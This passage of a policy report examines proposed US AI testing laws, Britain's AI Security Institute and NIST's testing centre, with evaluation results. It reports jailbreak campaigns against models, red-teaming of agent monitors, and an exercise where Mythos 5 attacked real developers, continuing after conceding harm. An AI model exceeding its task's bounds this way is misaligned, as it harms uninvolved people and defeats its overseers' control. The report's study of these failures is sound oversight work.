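Three months is very little time to design tests, try them on real systems and fix their faults. The departments could finish the early steps ahead of schedule, and NIST could prepare while the working group was still writing. But a late memorandum would push back the working group's deadlines without extending the two-year limit for the testbeds.

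The bill also provides no money, so NIST would have to pay for its first demonstration from its existing budget. It would tell Congress what funding and staff it needed in a report due 180 days after it completed that demonstration. If the bill became law in early 2027 and everyone used all the time allowed, the report would arrive in about mid-2029. By then agencies would probably be using several later generations of models.

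The working group's strategy would have to identify the standards it considers necessary for properties such as reliability, capability, privacy and security. The list includes a system's "bounds for applicability", meaning the conditions in which people can expect it to work. This addresses the problem Huang raised with the tool for spotting collapsed lungs.

In the statement from Durbin's office, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the bill, saying that organisations are using AI in high-stakes settings "without independent oversight or clear standards". The bill would help with standards more than with oversight. No agency would have to use the standards or stop using a system that did badly on them, and developers of unreleased models could ignore the programme. Its sponsors fairly describe it as groundwork for broader national standards.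 Federal agencies use many of the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so good measures for one group of users could help the others.

### The platform NIST built without the bill

In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a testbed of its own, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). A "data provider" submits a dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the held-out data. All participation is voluntary. NIST publishes the scores on a leaderboard, with measures of uncertainty.

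NIST's road map (2026) says that the platform launched with three tasks and results from a single model. The tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and has planned four phases of growth, with no dates because the phases depend on capacity and on how many people take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

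A federal agency could use AITE to find out how well several models handle its own work, which is close to what the TEST AI Act's sponsors want. The bill would add the Energy Department's facilities, a public measurement strategy and a report to Congress. It would also set deadlines, which AITE does not have. The government would learn little about dangerous abilities from either project, at least at first. AITE's genomics task measures whether a model can analyse images correctly, so a high score would not show whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

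### Taking part without having to pass

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require a developer to give the energy secretary, on request, the system's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about its design and training. Once the Department of Energy had the weights, it could run and study the model on its own computers for as long as it liked. That is more than testers get under AL3, the deepest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues describe, which lets testers do the same work but doesn't require giving them a copy of the model.

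The department would offer classified tests. In some of these, red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to jailbreak a model, or bypass its safeguards. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. It would have to set up the programme within 90 days and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, months before the TEST AI Act's working group had to finish its strategy.

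The bill has no safety criteria or approval step. It bans a developer from releasing a model unless the developer is "in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires it to participate in the programme and provide materials on request. A developer that did both could release a model that had performed very badly in every test. It could apparently also release the model before the tests were finished, since the bill sets no waiting period. Press accounts nevertheless made the bill sound like a licensing system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment".

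Even so, an energy secretary might be able to use the bill to block a release. The bill does not define "participate", so the department could interpret it to mean completing every test it scheduled. The secretary could also keep asking for more material, because the bill does not limit the number of requests and gives developers no procedure for appeal. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" in a comment that Reason quoted. The bill does not require a veto, but officials might plausibly use it as one. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation.

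There are decent reasons to leave out a pass mark. If the science is still too immature to certify a model as safe, as AISI judged in 2024, any mark Congress chose would be partly arbitrary. Developers might also cooperate more readily if a bad result could not stop a sale, though they would know that the results could lead to stricter laws later. But the department might find that a model helps people make nerve agents and have no clear power under this bill to keep it off the market. Customers might never hear of the finding, because the tests would be classified.

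A developer that refused to take part, withheld material or released a model in breach of the ban would pay at least $1 million a day. That comes to $365 million a year, which is comparable to the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model. A company earning billions from a model could afford that, but the bill doesn't cap the penalty.

The bill has two further weaknesses that a redraft could fix. It has no rules for protecting the weights the department collects, although a government store of several companies' best models would be a prime target for spies. It also provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News observes, and red teams that meet its standard are expensive.

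The list of things to test for is a harder problem. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, deception of a system's operators and threats to critical infrastructure. They also include significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. In Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, Blumenthal says that a federal body should look out for both kinds of threat. Officials would need economic data from after a model is released to see its effect on wages, which no laboratory test can show in the way that a red team can test whether the model is able to attack a power grid. The definition of loss of control is also broad. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so ordinary software faults would count unless the department set a stricter standard.

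### What counts as release

The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". This includes publishing the weights but not using the model inside the company, so the ban on release would not have applied to the internal model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) strongly supports the bill but regrets that developers would not have to disclose anything before they begin training a model or use it internally. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

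The gap may be somewhat narrower than MIRI suggests. The duties to take part and hand over material apply to every "covered" developer, a term that includes a company "taking steps to initiate a training run". The fines apply to those duties as well as to the ban on release. The secretary could therefore argue that a developer must answer questions about a model still in training. The developer might reply that the bill covers only a system that "was trained" with enough computing power, and that an unfinished one does not yet qualify. Even if the secretary won, officials might not know what to ask for, because the bill does not require developers to report new training runs.

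### The computing threshold

Like Biden's order, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill draws its line at 10^26 training operations. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total from the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a model, and the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

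The six comes from how training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs

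6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

and the bill applies. The line falls at about 16.7 trillion tokens, though nothing in particular happens to a model's abilities there.

Two models of the same size can also need very different amounts of computation to train. Many large models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A trillion-parameter model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the threshold.

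The formula is normally applied to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for success at practice tasks. The bill's wording seems to include this later training. If so, the model at 9 × 10^25 would cross the threshold if later training added only about 11% more computing power. The bill does not seem to count the computing power a model uses after training to reason through a question, even though this can make the model much more capable.

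That omission is central to Caputo's case against relying on such thresholds. Laws on frontier AI are based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs are the main source of new abilities, and Caputo argued in early 2025 that developers were running short of good data and turning to reasoning instead. The prediction that pretraining would stall now looks wrong, but the objection doesn't depend on it. AISI found that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times as much training compute, which makes the problem worse. At the low end of that range, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one at the threshold if its users knew how to get the most out of it.

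Caputo also explains why regulators like thresholds. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so officials have some chance of finding out who is behind them. The rules then apply to a few rich companies and not to small developers. A regulator can also apply a threshold before a model exists, whereas under a rule based on dangerous abilities, somebody has to test the model to find out whether the rule covers it.

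These are good reasons to use computing power to decide which models to test, and then use the tests to find out which ones are dangerous. The threshold for testing should be low, since testing a harmless model wastes some money while missing a dangerous one could be disastrous. There should also be a way to include models that fall below the threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a threshold low enough to include even the sparse model above, and it lets the European Commission designate other models because of what they can do.

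Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets only the higher threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This would stop the department from expanding its own authority, though it would also leave any change to the threshold dependent on Congress. Congress has not yet voted on the bill.

### Where the bills stand

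In mid-2026 both bills were still in the Senate Commerce Committee. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1633* recorded no action on the TEST AI Act after its referral there, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed the same for the Risk Evaluation Act. In March, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who also sponsors the TEST AI Act, became the second Republican to sign on to the Risk Evaluation Act. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), Blackburn, who chaired one of the committee's subcommittees, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but opposition from AI companies could still stop it.

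The summer's break-ins gave the sponsors a stronger argument. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November elections and warned against smothering American innovation. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that wider Senate negotiations on AI safety had also stalled.

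Opponents also dislike the bill's reference to nationalisation. The programme would have to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", though the department could only propose such a step. Reason calls the reference ominous, while MIRI welcomes it as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. Reason also objects more broadly that testing would take time and money that American companies need to stay ahead. The bill demands less than the approval process Reason describes, so the delay could be short, but that would depend largely on how often the secretary asked for more material.

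Some advocates now want Congress to go further than either bill. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The TEST AI Act, which Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed, would provide neither. Other legislators have written rival bills. Senator Mark Warner introduced one in July that would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

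Both testbed bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law before then, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The first TEST AI Act lapsed in the same way two years earlier. Democrats will control the next Congress. Continuous independent evaluation of frontier models is among the leading proposals for AI legislation, but legislators have not agreed on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

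## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain built its testbed without passing a law. In June 2023, the government's technology department employed one AI researcher. Within a year, the government's testing institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to a progress report from the AI Security Institute (AISI) (2024). By the end of 2025, the institute had evaluated more than 30 leading models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, that it succeeded because it had early political support, money, freedom to operate and talented staff. AISI hired many of those staff from Google DeepMind and other leading developers.

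### Origins and place in government

Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, told a UK parliamentary committee that AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became an institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described its aim as ensuring that Britain and the world "are not caught off guard" by progress in AI. According to the same document, the institute's research would inform policy and provide technical tools for regulation.

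In February 2025, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. In a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), a minister said that the team worked on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it did not focus on freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. The minister said that these had always been the team's priorities, which is only partly true. In 2024, AISI listed "societal impacts" among its main areas of testing, including whether models can manipulate people's beliefs. It continued this work under the new name, and in December 2025 published a large study of how chatbots persuade people.

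AISI has always been part of a government department. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the technology department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister directly. In September, Jade Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

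The move should make it easier for AISI to warn the people in charge. It also shows that the institute has little protection, since a prime minister who can move it without a new law could probably break it up without one too. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, has warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Losing staff would hurt AISI more than most government bodies, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

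### How AISI tests

AISI's least resource-intensive tests are sets of questions. It prefers open-ended questions to multiple choice because they reveal more about what a model knows. Software can't mark the answers against a simple key, so experts write a marking guide and a second AI model does the grading. Staff then check its grades against those of human experts. In 2024, AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, since sets of questions don't reflect how real users behave.

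Expert red-teamers fill some of that gap. In scenario-based probing, they work through the known steps of a particular crime and see where the model helps. In goal-based probing, they start from a goal as broad as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model can get. Red-teamers usually run each scenario only once, so their work is better for showing that something can happen than for estimating how often it does.

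Small design choices can change the results of studies with human participants. AISI has to decide whether the comparison group may use the internet, how long participants get, and how to make sure volunteers try as hard as someone with a real motive would. If volunteers make less effort, the study may understate how much the model could help a determined criminal.

AISI also runs models as agents on long tasks, such as the hacking challenges it gave o1. Its staff write these tests in Inspect, software they built for their own use and released for free in 2024. Inspect handles the work common to most evaluations, such as prompting a model, connecting it to tools, running it through many steps and grading the result. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a kit for building sandboxes and a tool for searching transcripts. Another program, optstop, stops a test once its estimates are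 precise enough and uses the saved computing power where estimates are still uncertain.

Anyone can use Inspect to rerun a published test on another model, so other governments and universities can check AISI's methods without its permission. CEPA credits the institute with publishing its methods and findings, but AISI wrote in December 2025 that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so outsiders can't check most of them.

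### The Mythos tests

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to CEPA, no other body outside the United States received access to judge the model's safety.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, describes two kinds of test, one of which was a set of separate hacking challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

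A real attack requires using dozens of such skills in the right order, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one called "The Last Ones", an agent has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

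Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI concluded only that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network once somebody had given it a way in. The ranges had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. CEPA reported that AISI had warned Mythos could hack "previously secure critical infrastructure", which goes well beyond what AISI concluded.

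A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. With so few attempts, the rise from the earlier version's three successes on The Last Ones to six is weak evidence of improvement. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Finishing Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence that the model had improved. If it had, a regulator that tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the newer one, which had the same name.

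AISI also tracks the whole field with a measure called a time horizon. It estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes. If this length doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months on software engineering tasks.

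The newest models are close to the limit of what this test can measure. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the allowance on the ranges. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The published trend is therefore useful for seeing how fast models are improving, but it understates what an attacker with more computing power could do.

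The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of two years of such testing. It covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The hacking findings dated quickly. Two months after publication, AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen by about 40%. Annual reports are too infrequent for a field that moves this fast, so the shorter posts AISI publishes between them are probably more useful to officials.

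### What AISI found about safeguards

AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes an exercise with 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which AISI did not name. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, about one per 29 attempts, and every model failed at least some of the time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that works even against the best-defended systems and finds "universal jailbreaks", which are attacks that work across many harmful requests.

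Developers have acted on such findings. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let people get help with biological weapons, and CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. This is probably the clearest case of AISI's testing making a product safer, and AISI had no legal power to require the fixes. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, though, because it could fix the weaknesses without giving up the release. The case is weak evidence of what a developer would do about a danger it could not fix in time.

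Fixing particular vulnerabilities doesn't show that a model has no others, and developers can't add filters to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For such models, AISI has studied leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, it found that this worked well for models of proteins, but that someone might be able to undo it by training the model further.

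Some of AISI's red-teamers now attack the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents. These monitors matter more as companies do more of their work with unreleased models, because filters on the public product don't cover models used inside the company.

### The July incident and the follow-up

AISI's own monitoring needed to improve. In July 2026, as described above, agents in one of its hacking exercises acted against real people and organisations. AISI had published a test in March of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, but the July agents did not need to break out of one to do this.

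The exercise was meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models. The AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). However, many of the Mythos 5 actions came from a single agent, and the runs were not independent.

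Mythos 5 targeted two unconnected software developers after mistaking them for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). At one point, it reasoned that GitHub, the site where the developers kept their code, was probably real, but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

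AISI and Anthropic then tried to find out why. Long-running agents periodically condense their history into a summary and continue from there. AISI gave Mythos 5 such a summary, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model whether going ahead would do harm, it often said yes and then went ahead. AISI called this "motivated reasoning", because the model's mistakes about whether its targets were real always favoured continuing the attack.

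*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a separate analysis by Anthropic. Anthropic restarted the task many times from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These figures measure how each model behaves once it is in that situation, which may be rare. They suggest, however, that the original attack was not a fluke and that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to it. Telling such a model that its surroundings are real would not have been enough to make the exercise safe.

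By the end of September, AISI was testing whether other models would attempt the same sort of attack in simulations. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for misbehaviour it might have missed, and had said METR would review the incident independently. An outside review is especially important because otherwise only AISI would have investigated its own mistakes. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in September that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all of the summer's incidents, including AISI's.

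### Whether the findings reach regulators

Narayan's statement is also some of the best evidence that ministers use AISI's work. In it, Narayan told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every five months, a rounded version of AISI's figure. The statement listed new spending, including £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say that AISI's results had led to the spending, and ministers might have approved it without them.

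AISI's clearest way to influence the rules is through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The two have jointly published advice on using AI for defence. Narayan said that the government would consider stronger protections for autonomous AI systems in the NCSC's guidance, in its framework for assessing important organisations, and in a forthcoming statutory code of practice. AISI is to supply evidence for all three. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require critical services such as hospitals and power companies to manage threats to their systems, including those from AI.

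Most of these measures would make organisations that might be attacked, such as hospitals, harder to hack, which is worth doing however dangerous the models are. They don't require AI developers to let anyone test a model, or to delay one that does badly in tests. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that the British laws that could apply to AI mostly do so once a system is in use, and so leave the responsibility with users. Regulators can't test a model before release or stop the release. AISI's findings have clearly informed ministers and the advice that organisations receive, but they have not yet led to a law that binds the developers whose models it tests.

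### The argument over a statutory basis

Keir Starmer's earlier Labour government planned such a law. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, it would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body. The bill never appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement towards one in Burnham's first weeks.

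Pressure for legislation grew after the summer's incidents. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator with power to enforce it. Its chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of legal power to access models or halt their release.

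The business committee praises AISI's work but says that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 another committee of MPs said some developers had not let AISI test models before release, and asked the next government to identify any that had refused. Anthropic's reported refusal over Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 suggests that even a close partner may deny access. Differing assessments could be a worse problem, because if AISI thought a model too dangerous to release and its developer disagreed, the developer would decide.

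Defenders of the present arrangement reply that AISI gets good access because it can't punish anyone. A company might be less open with a body that could fine it or block its product. Developers switch off their filters for AISI and discuss weaknesses they would not want made public. CEPA attributes some of this trust to the staff AISI hired from the industry.

This is a good argument for testers to stay on friendly terms with the engineers, but it doesn't help when a company refuses a test, which may be when officials most need one.

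Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the business committee's plan to divide the work. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would provide the technical evidence. A separate regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

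Dividing the work would keep AISI's staff out of enforcement, but developers would know that whatever they showed AISI might reach the regulator, and would probably trust it somewhat less. A legal right of access would make AISI less dependent on that trust, though, and companies could still volunteer more than the law required. On balance, the committee's plan looks better than either leaving AISI with no legal backing or giving its testers the power to punish developers.

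Enforcement would still be difficult because most leading developers are based in the United States and China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. It would have much less influence over a model that a company used only in its own laboratories abroad, as OpenAI did with the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Burnham wants international principles to come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a statement on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks when it leads the G20 group of large economies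 in 2027. An agreement that included the United States and China could reach developers that a British regulator could not. Until there is such an agreement, or Parliament legislates, AISI will have to keep asking companies for permission to test their models.

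## The US testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology

The main American testing body also needs companies' permission to test unreleased models, and it has much less money than AISI. It is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years.

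### Three names

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, on President Biden's instructions (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Its original task was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI (NIST, August 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Elizabeth Kelly, then the director, said that innovation depends on safety.

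In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. But the centre's main duties stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It would still write guidance, make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for dangers.

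The centre's priorities changed more than its duties. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping people deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. The centre's mission statement also includes looking for backdoors in foreign systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

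It is awkward for the centre to both test American companies' models and promote those companies abroad. If the centre found that an American model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could cite the finding as a reason to restrict the model.

Very little changed when the centre took its third name. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". NIST now uses the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI".

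### The agreements with developers

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together a few months later.

Elon Musk's company xAI had also signed an agreement by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. By then, the centre had renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI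 were continuing on updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where staff can use secret information in their questions. The centre's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it depends on other agencies for much of the expertise in classified testing. It organises their help through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs.

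The taskforce began in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members develop tests together and do joint red-teaming on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

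This arrangement is sensible for a small civilian office. The centre could never hire enough weapons scientists, and most of them would not want to leave their laboratories. But the centre's most sensitive tests therefore depend on people with other employers and other duties.

NIST expects the agreements to lead to shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and a clearer understanding in government of what AI can do. NIST does not mention any power to delay a release. If the centre found a serious danger, it could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but would have to rely on others to act.

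### Testing a Chinese model

The centre can test an open-weight model without an agreement because it can download a copy. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July, weeks after White House officials had told the centre to stop issuing such reports.

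Staff ran the model on servers the centre controlled, using the settings Z.ai recommended. To check for mistakes in their setup, they first reproduced Z.ai's own results on two tests. They used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

The testers reached the American models through cloud services. For tests of ability, they used versions without the developers' external filters. But all the models kept the refusals they had learned in training, so these scores may still understate what some of them can do.

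| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking) | Public | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | Secret | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
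| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can and scores points for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 earned about half as many points as GPT-5.5.

The centre then combined the results of 15 benchmarks, taken by 35 models, into a single scale. It used item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model succeeds is

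*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The centre sets the scale so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If GLM-5.2 has even odds on some task, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one and succeeds 10/11, or about 91%, of the time. A model 200 points ahead has odds of √10 to one and succeeds about 76% of the time.

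On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On a separate scale for hacking, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This fits AISI's finding that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks.

The formula for a single ability score treats one model's lead over another as the same on every kind of task, but GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in mathematics and was far behind them on PortBench. The mathematics tests were also too easy to separate the best models. The individual hacking results are more useful than the overall six-month lag for deciding whether GLM-5.2 is dangerous.

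PortBench is the centre's own secret test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by less than 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but by 36 points on PortBench. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The centre replied that GLM-5.2 was significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

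The scores don't prove that Z.ai trained its model on the public questions, because the two tests measure different skills. They also rank the American models differently. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. The secret test still shows that Z.ai's claim was too broad, whatever the reason.

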